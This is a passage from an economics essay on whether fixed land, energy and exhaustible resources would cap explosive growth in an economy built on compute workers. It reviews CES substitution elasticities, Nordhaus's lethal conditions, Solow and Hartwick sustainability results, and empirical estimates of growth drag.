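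Hammond expects the return on research, which Bloom and colleagues put at 0.32, to fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. He also notes that scientific findings are not the same as useful output. His doubts are reasonable, since nobody has measured this return in an economy with billions of researchers. But at a land share of 5 percent, growth would keep accelerating until the return had fallen to 0.05, while at a share of 20 percent, a fall to 0.20 would be enough to stop the acceleration.

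Hammond's example of Qatar is weaker. He argues that the country treats its guest workers badly because a nearly unlimited supply of migrants makes each additional one worth little. But Qatar has added workers much faster than the other inputs they need, whereas an economy of compute workers would build more machines as it added workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that some resource constraint must eventually stop growth. They argue that this matters only if the constraint binds soon enough to prevent explosive growth, and that people who raise the objection rarely say when it would. They estimate that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even if resource use grew just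 as fast, and that this leaves room for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less.

The arithmetic roughly supports their claim, but with little margin. At 30 percent a year, output rises a hundredfold in less than 18 years. The same increase over 20 years averages 26 percent a year, just short of their threshold. But their land figures allow only a 67-fold increase, which growth of 30 percent a year would reach in 16 years. So they have shown that there is room for about a decade and a half of explosive growth, or longer if the economy comes to produce more from each unit of land and energy.

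They also tried to estimate the chance that such a bottleneck appears in time. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. After considering the specific resources, they lowered that estimate and judged it unlikely that fixed inputs would block explosive growth. The 40 percent figure deserves little weight because it rests on a single past bottleneck.

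The two ways of modeling scarcity can give different results for the same economy. With cheap compute workers and a land share of 5 percent, output reaches a hundred times its starting level after about 15 years. The average product has fallen by only about a fifth, so diminishing returns have barely slowed the economy. But if resource use has grown as fast as output, it has already used up the room for growth that Erdil and Besiroglu counted. The formula doesn't capture this limit because it keeps land's share at 5 percent at every scale. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share would rise as the economy grew, and growth could stop much sooner than the table suggests.

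## When an input cannot be replaced

The growth formula that includes land assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one, which keeps land's share fixed. If the true elasticity is below one, output has an upper limit, no matter how much machinery is added.

### How the elasticity determines land's share

Let K be the stock of machines and compute workers together, and W the amount of land. The elasticity of substitution between them is

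σ = (percentage change in K/W) ÷ (percentage change in the price of W relative to K)

where the price of an input is the cost of using it for a year. In a chapter of Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), a volume of conference papers, the economist Joseph Stiglitz describes the extremes. If σ is zero, firms use the two inputs in the same proportions whatever they cost. If σ is infinite, firms stop using an input as soon as its relative price rises.

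A single firm takes prices as given and chooses its mix of inputs, but in a whole economy with a fixed amount of land, the mix determines the prices. As the stock grows, there is more machinery per acre and rents rise. By the definition of σ, a 1 percent rise in K/W raises the relative price of land by 1/σ percent. But there is also 1 percent less land per unit of stock, so land's income relative to the stock's income changes by 1/σ − 1 percent.

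If σ is 0.5, land's income relative to the stock's rises by 1 percent each time the stock grows by 1 percent and land stays fixed, so land's share of total income climbs toward 100 percent. If σ is 1, land's higher relative price and smaller relative quantity cancel out, and its share stays constant. If σ is 2, land's relative income falls by about half a percent for each 1 percent of growth in the stock, and its share shrinks toward zero.

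The production function with these properties is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [0.95 × K^ρ + 0.05 × W^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y, K and W all equal one at the start because of the units chosen, and 0.05 is land's initial share. As σ approaches one, the function approaches the earlier formula, Y = K^0.95 × W^0.05.

### A ceiling at 20 times today's output

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With land fixed at one, the function simplifies to

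Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05)

Raising the stock tenfold gives 1/0.145, so output rises 6.9-fold and land's share reaches 34 percent. Raising it a hundredfold gives 1/0.0595, so output rises 16.8-fold and land's share reaches 84 percent. More machinery can shrink the first term almost to nothing, but the second term stays at 0.05, so output can never pass 20 times its starting level.

An input is essential if any given amount of it puts a ceiling on output, however much of the other inputs there is. In the CES function, an input is essential whenever σ is below one. The ceiling, as a multiple of initial output, is (1/initial share)^(σ/(1 − σ)). For an input with an initial share of 5%, the ceiling is 20 times initial output at σ = 0.5 and 160,000 times at σ = 0.8. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling.

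The table applies these cases to the economy that builds cheap compute workers. That economy would grow by 44 percent a year if it needed no land. Every row assumes that land initially receives 5 percent of income and that there is no new technology.

| σ | Output after ten years | Land's share after ten years | Years of growth above 30 percent | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 51 percent | 4 | 20 times |
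| 0.8 | 22 times | 11 percent | 10 | 160,000 times |
| 1 | 25 times | 5 percent | about 18 | none |
| 2 | 30 times | 1 percent | no end | none |

The economy in the top row has a short boom. But its growth in the first year is only about half a percentage point lower than at σ = 1, so it would be hard to tell from early growth which case the economy was in. Knowing that the land share is low today would not help either, since all four economies start with the same share.

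Growth also stops well short of the ceiling, because the return on further investment becomes too low to justify it. At σ = 0.5, multiplying the stock by 100 raises its total earnings less than threefold. In the economy where a compute worker costs as much as a machine, output levels off at 11 times its starting level, compared with 1.5 million times when σ = 1 and the land share is the same.

Trammell and Korinek use σ = 1 partly as a compromise. They consider it optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all, which is roughly what σ > 1 implies.

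But σ need not stay constant. Stiglitz pointed out that the long-run outcome depends on what σ becomes when the resource is very scarce, and that its present value may be a poor guide. Replacing land with machinery may be easy at first and nearly impossible later, or hard at first and then easy once scarcity makes an entirely different technology worth using. He knew of no convincing test for such changes, and suspected that the statistical errors would be large enough for optimists and pessimists to keep arguing.

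Substitution can also happen without any change in how firms make things. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of land per unit, but some products need less than others. When rents rise, people buy more of the products that need little land, and the economy uses less land per unit of output. So an economy's σ can be well above zero even if every factory's is zero.

### Nordhaus's lethal conditions

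In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a study sponsored by the Club of Rome, predicted that growth would end within a century in a sudden decline of population and industry. Most runs of its computer model, which had about 150 variables, ended in collapse, as did most runs of the version behind a 1992 sequel. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, showed that a few lines of ordinary growth theory produce the same result. The paper lists four "lethal conditions," any of which would end growth if technology did not improve.

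Land is the simplest case. If it is essential, its share of income approaches 100 percent and output stops growing. If the population then keeps growing by 1 percent a year, output per person falls by 1 percent a year.

An essential exhaustible resource, such as a fuel with no substitute, limits growth more severely than land does. An economy can make a finite stock last forever only by using a little less each year, and output eventually has to shrink at the same rate as resource use. Groth (2007) draws the same contrast between Malthus and Ricardo, who were thinking of land and expected stagnation, and *The Limits to Growth*, which warned of something worse.

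Another condition is that higher incomes lead to more people. The population then grows until wages fall to subsistence, and if an exhaustible resource is also essential, the number of people it can support shrinks toward zero. Human families in rich countries no longer behave this way. Compute workers would fit the assumption much better, because investors would keep building them as long as they earned more than they cost.

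The last condition is pollution that builds up and has a catastrophic threshold. If emissions per unit of output cannot fall, the highest output an economy can sustain is

(natural removal rate × threshold) ÷ emissions per unit of output

As an illustration, Nordhaus supposed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be catastrophic and that the world could not reduce its emissions per unit of output. World output could then have risen only about a quarter above its level at the time. Nordhaus added that nobody had shown any of these assumptions to be realistic.

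The two *Limits* studies tested their model by doubling the stock of resources or farm output, and it still collapsed. Nordhaus explains that these tests left the lethal conditions in place. In the example with σ = 0.5, doubling the land raises the ceiling from 20 to 40 times initial output, but an economy growing by 30 percent a year would use up the difference in less than three years. Markets could not rescue an economy from a lethal condition either, because high prices show that an input is scarce but do not remove the scarcity. Nordhaus did not think the conditions held, however. Whether they do depends on σ and the pace of technology, which theory alone cannot determine.

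### Living off a finite stock

*The Limits to Growth* also prompted three papers in 1974 on how long an economy can live off an exhaustible resource. Pezzey and Toman (2002) compare them in *The Economics of Sustainability*. All three assume that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and the resource is one, so production always needs some of the resource, but enough capital can make up for having very little of it.

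Robert Solow showed that consumption could stay constant forever, with a constant population and no new technology, if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with 300 units of capital, and that capital's share is 30 percent and the resource's is 10 percent. Doubling the capital then makes up for cutting resource use to an eighth. John Hartwick later showed that consumption stays constant if the economy invests exactly the income that the resource earns, which here is 10 units a year. At that rate, capital doubles after 30 years and triples after 60, by which time resource use has fallen to a twenty-seventh of its initial level. Resource use over all future time adds up to 15 years' worth at the initial rate, so a stock of that size never runs out.

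If the two shares were equal, doubling capital would only offset halving resource use. Use would then fall too slowly for any finite stock to last.

Stiglitz's chapter in Smith's volume extends the result to other values of σ. When σ is above one, constant consumption is possible whatever the shares are. When it is below one, constant consumption is impossible without better technology, because a finite stock can yield only a finite amount of output. If a resource has a 5 percent share, σ = 0.5, and a supply that would last 50 years at today's rate of use, output per unit of the resource can never exceed 20 times its present level. The whole stock can therefore support at most 1,000 years' worth of today's output. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would use that up in 22 years at most.

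A society that could keep consumption constant might still not do so. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal worked out the best plan for a society that gives less weight to the welfare of later generations. Under this plan, consumption may rise for a while but then falls toward zero, because earlier generations use too much of the resource and invest too little to sustain it. Stiglitz's *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1974) is more hopeful. It names three forces that work against resource limits: better technology, capital that replaces resources, and returns to scale. If technology improves fast enough, consumption per person can keep rising even while the population grows.

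Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) emphasize that Solow's result does not hold if capital wears out at a constant rate. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year in the example above, replacing it takes all 100 units of output once capital reaches 2,000 units. Capital therefore cannot grow without limit, so resource use cannot keep falling and the resource eventually runs out. Since machines and chips wear out, a real economy would need new technology to keep consumption constant.

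Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, two economists who wanted economics to take physics seriously, had the more basic objection that, with σ at one, an economy with enough machinery could build a steel bridge from a gram of iron. Pezzey and Toman agree that the formula is inconsistent with any minimum need for energy and materials. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that Daly had misunderstood what such models are for. The 1979 chapter had already set aside the laws of thermodynamics as a very long-run problem and covered only the nearer future. Georgescu-Roegen found this evasive, because resource scarcity concerns the entire future.

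Stiglitz's defense is reasonable for an economy growing by 3 percent a year, because output takes 156 years to rise a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year it takes less than 18 years, so a problem that economists could leave to the distant future would arrive within a working lifetime.

### Making each unit of the resource go further

Technology can raise the ceiling by getting more out of the same land. Let B be the productivity of an acre relative to today, so that B doubles if crop yields double or solar panels turn twice as much sunlight into electricity. In the CES function, W becomes B × W. In the example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling becomes 20 × B times initial output, so doubling B raises it from 20 to 40 times initial output.

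For any σ below one, output cannot outgrow B in the long run. Sustained growth of 30 percent a year eventually requires each acre to become 30 percent more productive every year, which means doubling about every two and a half years.

An exhaustible resource requires faster improvement in technology, which also has to make up for the decline in use. A supply that would last 100 years at today's rate can last forever if use falls by 1 percent a year. Each unit of the resource then has to become about 1 percent more productive every year to keep output constant, and about 31 percent more productive for output to grow by 30 percent a year. Stiglitz's chapter shows that any steady improvement, however slow, is enough for constant consumption. But the slower the improvement, the less of the resource the economy can use at the start.

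General improvements in technology, which make every input more productive, raise long-run growth much less when σ is below one. With σ at one and a land share of 5 percent, general progress of 1 percent a year supported long-run growth of 20 percent. With σ below one, land's share keeps rising, each round of saving adds less to output, and growth eventually falls to 1 percent, the rate at which technology raises the ceiling on output. This can take an extremely long time if σ is close to one.

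Nordhaus calculated how much general progress is needed to keep output per person from falling when σ is one. In his illustration, labor earns 60 percent of income, capital 20 percent, land 10 percent and other resources 10 percent. The population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use falls by half a percent. The required rate of progress is only 0.25 percent a year, compared with a historical rate of 1 to 2 percent in developed countries. If compute workers take over labor's share and the economy is to grow by 30 percent a year, the required rate by the same formula is about 6 percent. With a land share of 5 percent and no exhaustible resource, it is 1.5 percent, which is within the historical range.

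Resource-saving technology also makes σ hard to infer from history. Stiglitz's chapter notes that land once earned as much as 50 percent of income and now earns far less, although there are many more people per acre. One explanation is that σ is not low and other inputs replaced land easily. Another is that σ is low but farmers learned to get more from each acre faster than the other inputs grew. If the second explanation is right, land will remain a minor constraint only if this technology speeds up along with the rest of the economy.

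Technology might make land more productive as land becomes scarce, since scarcity makes such inventions more valuable. Trammell and Korinek note that inventors have tended to profit most from making labor more productive, because labor was the input that limited output. If land came to earn most of the economy's income, the same incentive would apply to land, and compute workers could do much of the research. But their research could not raise crop yields or the efficiency of solar panels beyond what physics allows.

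## How easily capital has replaced energy, materials and land

Economists have estimated σ for energy many times, but for land and minerals only occasionally. Machinery can hardly replace energy within a year or so, but over decades it can replace a good deal, and σ may be close to one. Estimates for land and other natural resources are closer to two, but they come mostly from comparing countries that trade with each other, so they probably overstate how easily capital could replace these resources in the world as a whole.

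### Complements or substitutes

When energy gets more expensive, a factory can respond by buying more equipment or less. It might add insulation and heat exchangers to save energy, or it might buy less equipment because most of it now costs more to run. Economists call two inputs substitutes if a higher price for one raises demand for the other, and complements if it lowers that demand.

Early studies disagreed about whether capital can replace energy. Berndt and Wood (1975) studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1971, using a flexible formula that lets each pair of inputs have its own elasticity. When the price of energy rose by 1 percent, manufacturers used 0.5 percent less of it. They replaced some of the energy with labor but also used less capital, so capital and energy were complements. Griffin and Gregory (1976) pooled data from several countries and found that the two were substitutes.

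The two pairs also explained their conflicting results differently. Griffin and Gregory argued that yearly data from one country capture only what firms can change quickly, whereas differences between countries reflect decades of adjustment. Berndt and Wood replied that their critics had left materials out of the calculation, which could distort the result.

Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2006), in *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, collected 156 estimates of σ from 21 studies of developed countries. They point out that part of the dispute was about definitions. Suppose a 1 percent rise in the price of energy lowers energy use by 0.5 percent and the demand for capital by 0.1 percent. Capital and energy are then complements, but capital per unit of energy has risen by 0.4 percent, so σ is 0.4. This definition of σ, the Morishima elasticity, is one of several that apply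 when there are more than two inputs, and it is close to the original idea. About 35 percent of the estimates of how capital demand responds to energy prices were negative, but none of these makes it impossible for capital to replace energy.

After adjusting for differences in method, Koetse and colleagues put σ at 0.64 in the short run, 0.89 in the medium run and 1.21 in the long run. This supports Griffin and Gregory, because the short-run figure is for studies that follow one place over time and the long-run figure is for studies that compare places. Leaving out materials barely changed σ, though it did change the estimates of capital demand, in the wrong direction to explain the dispute.

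The long-run figure matters most for decades of growth, but it is also the weakest, because only two of the studies compared places at a single date, one for American manufacturing in 1971 and one for American farming in 1982. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.73, so σ could be above or below one. The team also discarded significantly negative estimates, which is reasonable because theory rules them out, but this raises the average a little. Capital replaced fuels more easily than it replaced energy in general. There was no clear sign that it also replaced electricity more easily, and compute workers run on electricity.

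The published version, *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (2008), compared regions and periods and found that capital and energy were substitutes in all of them, though to very different degrees.

*Production Functions for Climate Policy Modeling* (van der Werf, 2007) reports lower values for seven industries in 12 rich countries from 1978 to 1996. Here σ measures how easily capital and labor together replace energy. It ranges from 0.16 (transport equipment) to 0.62 (basic metals) across industries, and from 0.15 (Sweden) to 0.61 (Belgium) across countries. It is statistically significantly below one in every industry and every country. The study used year-to-year changes, so its estimates mostly reflect quick responses.

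The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed formula. Van der Werf preferred a formula that combines capital with labor first and then adds energy. With the same data, combining capital with energy first gives a σ between capital and energy of 0.80 to 1.00, but that formula explains only about 15 percent of the variation, compared with 41 percent for the preferred one. Even the preferred formula failed a statistical test of its assumptions in every country and industry. Van der Werf kept it because climate models use the same kind.

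### Why the response takes years

A truck's fuel efficiency is mostly fixed when it leaves the factory. If diesel gets more expensive, the owner can drive less, but can't get a more efficient engine without buying one. Economists call this kind of capital putty-clay because its design is flexible like putty before it is built and rigid like fired clay afterward.

*Models of energy use* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 1999) uses a putty-clay model to explain why energy use hardly responds to price changes over time, yet differs greatly between countries with different energy prices. In this model, capital and energy are complements at first, because existing machines need the energy they were designed for. They become substitutes in the long run, as firms replace those machines with ones that suit the new price. The rival model lets firms alter any machine at a cost and treats capital and energy as complements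 even in the long run. It can match the same energy data, but it wrongly implies that countries where energy stays expensive are much poorer than others.

The speed of adjustment then depends on how fast machines wear out. *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand* (Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2019) shows that the response approaches its long-run size exponentially, at a rate determined by capital depreciation. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year and the economy does not grow, the first half of the response takes 13 to 14 years.

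Fast growth would shorten this, because most machines would be new. If machines wear out at the same rate, those built after a price change make up half the stock in just under nine years when the economy grows by 3 percent a year, and in a little over two years when it grows by 30 percent. So the very low short-run estimates are too pessimistic for a boom that lasts a decade, if engineers already know how to build machines that use less energy. If they have to invent them first, rapid replacement does not help much.

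### Saving energy by inventing

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, argue that energy savings came mostly from invention. They find that in the United States the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and other inputs is very low in the short run, but that energy-saving technology began advancing rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s.

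Their evidence for a low σ comes from energy's share of income. If the price of fuel doubles, fuel's share rises by about 40 percent when σ is 0.5 and roughly doubles when σ is near zero. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an earlier version of the work, shows that fossil fuel accounted for about 3 percent of American income in 1949. The share followed the price of fuel closely throughout, rising sharply after the first oil shock, falling steeply from 1981 to the late 1990s and then rising again.

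To estimate σ, they calculated the level of technology that each possible value implied for every year. They then chose the value that made technology change most smoothly, because inventions spread gradually and do not jump with the oil price. The estimate was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their later work uses 0.02.

It is sensible to assume that technology changes smoothly, but the method then counts anything that happens slowly as technology, so it can't measure long-run substitution. The data also cover only fossil fuels, which supplied 91 percent of American energy in 1949 and about 85 percent in 2008. As a result, replacing a coal plant with a nuclear one counted as an improvement in energy-saving technology.

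*Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), also by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, estimates that energy-saving technology barely improved between 1949 and 1973. Fossil fuel use per worker rose along with output per worker in those years. After 1973 the technology improved quickly and fuel use per worker fell, while output per worker kept growing. A Finnish study that Koetse and colleagues describe found a similar break in manufacturing, where capital and energy were complements until 1973 and substitutes from 1974 to 1981.

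A putty-clay economy would show much the same pattern even if nobody invented anything. Firms would replace old machines with existing designs that used less energy, so energy use would fall gradually after the price rise. The difference matters for long-run growth because firms eventually run out of existing designs to adopt, unless research adds new ones. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2017) includes both processes in a single model of American energy use. This seems the most realistic approach, but it doesn't show how much of the saving after 1973 came from each.

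The estimates agree more closely on the rate of energy saving. Van der Werf finds that technology made energy between 1.2 and 2.7 percent more productive each year, depending on the industry or country. Hassler and colleagues find an average of about 1.4 percent a year since 1949. Nearly all of that improvement came after 1973, which implies roughly 2 percent a year from then on. If capital can hardly replace energy (σ close to zero) and energy saving continues at 2 percent a year, an economy that grows by 30 percent a year needs about 27 percent more energy every year.

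Energy saving could speed up if energy became the main bottleneck. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* models a society that divides a fixed number of researchers between saving energy and making capital and labor more productive. Faster progress on one therefore means slower progress on the other, and the two tended to move in opposite directions in the American data. With the paper's parameters, energy would become 19 percent more productive each year if every researcher worked on it. That rate is far outside the observed range, so it deserves little confidence as a forecast. But the number of researchers limits the rate in the model, and compute workers could increase that number.

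### Land and minerals

Natural resources such as land earn a smaller share of income in rich countries than in poor ones. If σ were one, the share would be the same everywhere. Weil and Wilde (2009), in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, compared about 50 countries and found that a country twice as rich as another has a resource share between a quarter and a third smaller. If rich countries are rich because they have better institutions and more capital and skills per acre, this implies a σ between 1.66 and 2.56, and they settle on about two. They also cite Nordhaus and Tobin's 1972 estimate of 2.02, from American data for 1909 to 1958.

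These figures are fragile. Two of the six versions of the calculation gave −13 and 11.5, with margins of error larger than the estimates. Rich countries also have better seeds, fertilizer and mining methods, which get more from the same land and ore. As with the fall in land's share over time, the small share in rich countries could therefore reflect better technology combined with a low σ.

Trade is a bigger problem for applying the result to the whole world. Singapore can be rich with almost no farmland because farmers elsewhere grow its food. Weil and Wilde call σ infinite for some oil exporters, because a country like Nigeria would pump about as much oil with half as many people. But that oil has value only because other people have machines to burn it in. Weil and Wilde say that they are studying single countries and regions, and that a more crowded world could be worse off even if a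 more crowded country were not. International comparisons of energy use have the same weakness, since a country with expensive electricity can import its aluminum.

A newer estimate, from *Beneath the trees* (Benmir, Mori and colleagues, 2025), includes minerals. It uses World Bank data on the wealth of about 150 countries from 1995 to 2018 and a formula with six inputs: produced capital, human capital, energy, minerals, cropland and the services of forests. The paper estimates a single σ of 1.74 for all six, and other methods give between 1.65 and 1.79.

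The estimate is less informative about minerals and land than that narrow range suggests. When the team left out minerals, cropland and forests, σ was almost the same, at 1.73. Produced capital, human capital and energy have most of the weight in the formula, so they probably determine the result. A σ of 1.74 would also apply between capital and labor, where van der Werf finds 0.2 to 0.6 and Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing at most one. Most of the inputs are measured in dollars, so if cropland becomes scarce and its price rises, the data can record that as more cropland. Benmir and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim to have found causes.

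The estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, are more reliable for different kinds of energy because they use physical quantities. They range from 1.7 to 5.7 between fossil and renewable energy, and from 1.1 to 1.7 between coal and a combination of oil and gas. An economy that runs short of one fuel can therefore switch to another much more easily than it can do without energy.

| Study | Data | What replaces what | σ |
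|---|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues | United States, yearly from 1949 | Capital and labor for fossil fuel | 0.004, later 0.02 |
| van der Werf | 12 countries, 1978–1996 | Capital and labor for energy | 0.15 to 0.62 |
| Koetse and colleagues | 21 earlier studies | Capital for energy | 0.64 short run, 1.21 long run |
| Weil and Wilde | About 50 countries | Other inputs for land and minerals | 1.66 to 2.56 |
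| Benmir and colleagues | About 150 countries, 1995–2018 | Six inputs for one another | 1.65 to 1.79 |

### Applying the estimates to a hundred times the capital

All of these estimates are local, meaning that they describe how firms respond within the range of prices and quantities observed in the studies. An economy of compute workers could leave that range quickly. Suppose its capital grows a hundredfold while its energy supply stays fixed. The definition of σ implies that the price of energy relative to the yearly cost of a machine would rise tenfold if σ is two, a hundredfold if σ is one, and about 1,300-fold if σ is 0.64. None of the studies covers changes nearly that large. A growing energy supply would make the price rise smaller, but even a tenfold increase in capital per unit of energy would be far larger than any that American manufacturers experienced in the 1970s.

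Small errors in σ also produce large errors in projected output when extrapolated this far. If energy starts with a 5 percent share of income, the low end of Koetse and colleagues' long-run interval caps output at about 1,100 times its present level, and the high end implies no cap.

The estimates are probably too optimistic because the workers in these data were people. When energy became more expensive, the manufacturers Berndt and Wood studied used more labor. Unlike compute workers, the extra workers did not need electricity to think. An economy that replaced energy with compute workers would have to use some of the energy it saved to run them, and its total energy use would rise if they used more than it saved.

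Physics limits substitution as well. Separating aluminum from the oxygen in its ore takes about 8,000 kilowatt-hours of energy per tonne, however good the smelter is. Smelters now use 15,000, so spending more capital on better equipment can save less than half of the energy. Recycling avoids this step, but it can't increase the total amount of metal in use. For any product with a minimum energy requirement, σ may be one or higher while there is still waste to eliminate, but it must fall below one as energy use approaches the minimum. Once energy use reached that minimum, an economy could get more value from its energy only by changing what it makes.

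## Estimates of how much land and resources slow growth

Growth drag is the number of percentage points by which scarce land and resources lower the yearly growth rate. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate how fast the economy would grow with unlimited resources. Most estimates of the drag on the world economy in recent decades are below half a percentage point a year. But the drag rises with the growth rate, so it would be much larger in an economy whose workers are built from compute.

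### Nordhaus's estimates for 1980 to 2050

The paper in which Nordhaus set out the lethal conditions also contains the best-known estimate of growth drag, which is the difference in growth between two versions of the future. In the limited version, resources become scarcer and more expensive as the economy grows. In the unlimited version, buyers can have as much of each resource as they want at today's price. Irrigation water that costs $100 per acre-foot, for example, would become unlimited in this sense if someone learned to desalinate any amount of seawater at that price.

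| Source of drag | Loss of world output in 2050 | Growth drag, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3 percent | 0.155 |
| Land | 3.6 percent | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 3.0 percent | 0.044 |
| Nonfuel minerals | 2.0 percent | 0.029 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0 percent | 0.029 |
| Total | 19.4 percent | 0.309 |

In total, scarcity lowers growth from 2.6 to 2.29 percent a year. Growth per person falls by about a fifth, from 1.6 to 1.29 percent.

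The methods behind these figures vary a lot in quality. Nordhaus estimated the energy figure by running a model of the world's fuel supply twice, once with realistic reserves and once with unlimited cheap fuel. The minerals figure comes from extending a detailed study of copper, which alone accounts for about 0.01 points.

Nobody had studied land in the same detail, so Nordhaus used a shortcut from the economist Edward Denison and multiplied land's share of income by the economy's growth rate. The reasoning is that if land could grow as fast as everything else, it would add its share of that growth to output. A drag of 0.052 percentage points at 2.6 percent growth implies a land share of 2 percent, but elsewhere in the paper Nordhaus puts the share at 10 percent. That share would raise the drag from land to 0.26 points and the total drag to about half a point.

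The environmental figures are rougher still. Nordhaus's figure for warming is a compromise between estimates of the damage (0 to 2 percent of income) and of the cost of preventing it (1 to 5 percent). For local pollution, Nordhaus extrapolated from American spending on pollution control, which was 2.1 percent of output in 1990. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that such spending understates the true cost, because a sensible society will also limit pollution by producing less if it is expensive to clean up. He said the true drag could be two or three times the estimate based on spending. But even tripling the pollution estimate would add only 0.09 points to the total.

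Nordhaus also considered entropy, the steady loss of usable energy that worried Georgescu-Roegen, and put its drag on growth at zero. Nearly all the usable energy that the economy can deplete is in fuels, which the table already includes, and sunlight supplies far more energy than people use. The table leaves out tropical deforestation and the loss of genetic diversity, and Nordhaus called the estimates extremely tentative.

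### The forecast so far

About two-thirds of the forecast period has passed. If Nordhaus was right, world output in 2026 is about 13 percent lower than it would be with superabundant resources. Growth rates cannot confirm this, because many other things have changed them by more than 0.3 points.

Prices are a better test, since in Nordhaus's model fuels and minerals slow growth by becoming more expensive. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, collected prices for 65 nonrenewable resources from 1700 to 2018. Inflation-adjusted prices fluctuated strongly, but their long-run trends were flat or falling. These trends look more like the version of the model with unlimited resources, so the figures for energy and minerals, which make up 60 percent of the total, seem too high so far.

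There are two reasons not to lower the estimates of this drag to zero. Fuel was unusually expensive in 1980, which makes later prices look low. Also, better drilling and mining might have made prices fall much further if the best deposits had lasted, so depletion can cause a loss even when prices stay flat. Nordhaus cites studies of the American productivity slowdown after 1973, which was about 1.5 percentage points a year. They attribute roughly a quarter of a point to depletion, broadly defined to include the cost of controlling pollution. So even in the decade of the oil shocks, the drag was no larger than the average Nordhaus expected until 2050.

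### Reading the loss from today's prices

*Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* (Weitzman 1999) estimates the cost of finite minerals without forecasting technology or substitution. An owner of oil can sell it now or keep it in the ground. If a disastrous shortage were coming, oil would be extremely valuable later, so owners would hold it back and today's price would also be high. The price of oil minus the cost of extracting it, which economists call its rent, is therefore evidence of how scarce oil will become.

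Weitzman imagined a world in which oil and other minerals flow forever at today's rate and today's extraction cost. To compare it with the real world, he used a result from the theory of national income. An economy's net output, minus the rent on the minerals it uses up, equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as its actual future consumption. In the imagined world nothing gets used up, so there is nothing to subtract. The loss from finite minerals, as a fraction of consumption, is then

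total mineral rents ÷ net output

If net output is 100 and rents are 1, the loss is 1 percent, about what Weitzman found for the world. The formula holds for any elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and minerals, because rents already reflect how hard minerals will be to replace.

The result depends on owners foreseeing the future reasonably well. It also gives little weight to distant losses. At Weitzman's interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar lost a century from now counts for less than a cent today.

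This 1 percent is a loss in the level of consumption, not in its growth rate. If consumption would otherwise grow by 2.6 percent a year, a growth drag of about 0.02 percentage points would cause the same loss. Nordhaus's figures for energy and minerals add up to 0.18 points. The estimates differ partly because Weitzman's imagined world gets only today's quantity of minerals each year, while Nordhaus's unlimited economy can use more as it grows. Weitzman's estimate is a poor guide to the drag on fast growth, because an economy that doubles every few years would get most of the benefit of unlimited minerals from using more of them.

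### What natural resources earn

Denison's shortcut works for any resource whose share of income is known. Eden and Kuruc calculated natural resources' share of world income since 1970. It has varied between about 2 and 8 percent, mostly because of fossil fuels, with no lasting trend even though the world's population has doubled. They counted income from fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. They estimated farmland's income by multiplying the value of farm output by land's share of farming costs, which is 20 to 30 percent.

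Most national statistics include income from natural resources in capital's share, along with the earnings of machines and buildings. Sturgill (2009) separated the two in *Cross-country Variation in Factor Shares and its Implications for Development Accounting* and, like Weil and Wilde, found that natural resources earn a smaller share of income in richer countries. Eden and Kuruc's data for the United States, China and India also show the share falling as each country developed. The global share can still stay flat if poorer countries, where the share is higher, produce a growing part of world output.

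Eden and Kuruc infer from the flat share that σ is about one. Capital and labor have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish, which should have changed the share if σ were higher or lower. As with the earlier evidence on land, however, a low σ combined with resource-saving technology would also keep the share flat.

Their series leaves out urban land. They argue that people can make more of it by building on farmland, and that city sites are expensive because people want to live near one another, not because natural resources are scarce. They don't estimate the income from urban land. Suppose, for illustration, that rents on homes, shops and offices, including what owners in effect pay themselves, take 15 percent of all income, and that a third of this is for the site. Counting urban land would then add 5 percentage points to natural resources' share of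 income, roughly doubling it.

Their argument is convincing over the long run but weaker over a decade, when street plans and building rules limit the supply of good sites. The relevant share also depends on the question. A share of about 5 percent seems reasonable for production, since data centers and robot factories don't need to be downtown. Urban land matters much more for housing costs.

### A larger drag in poor countries

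*Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure* (Henderson, Jang and colleagues, 2023) finds much larger effects. The team divided 164 countries into 237,023 small squares and examined where people live. Within a country, people tend to settle where the land is most productive, so the team used settlement patterns to estimate how much each feature of climate and terrain is worth. They applied these estimates to climate forecasts for 2071 to 2100 to predict how each country's land quality will change.

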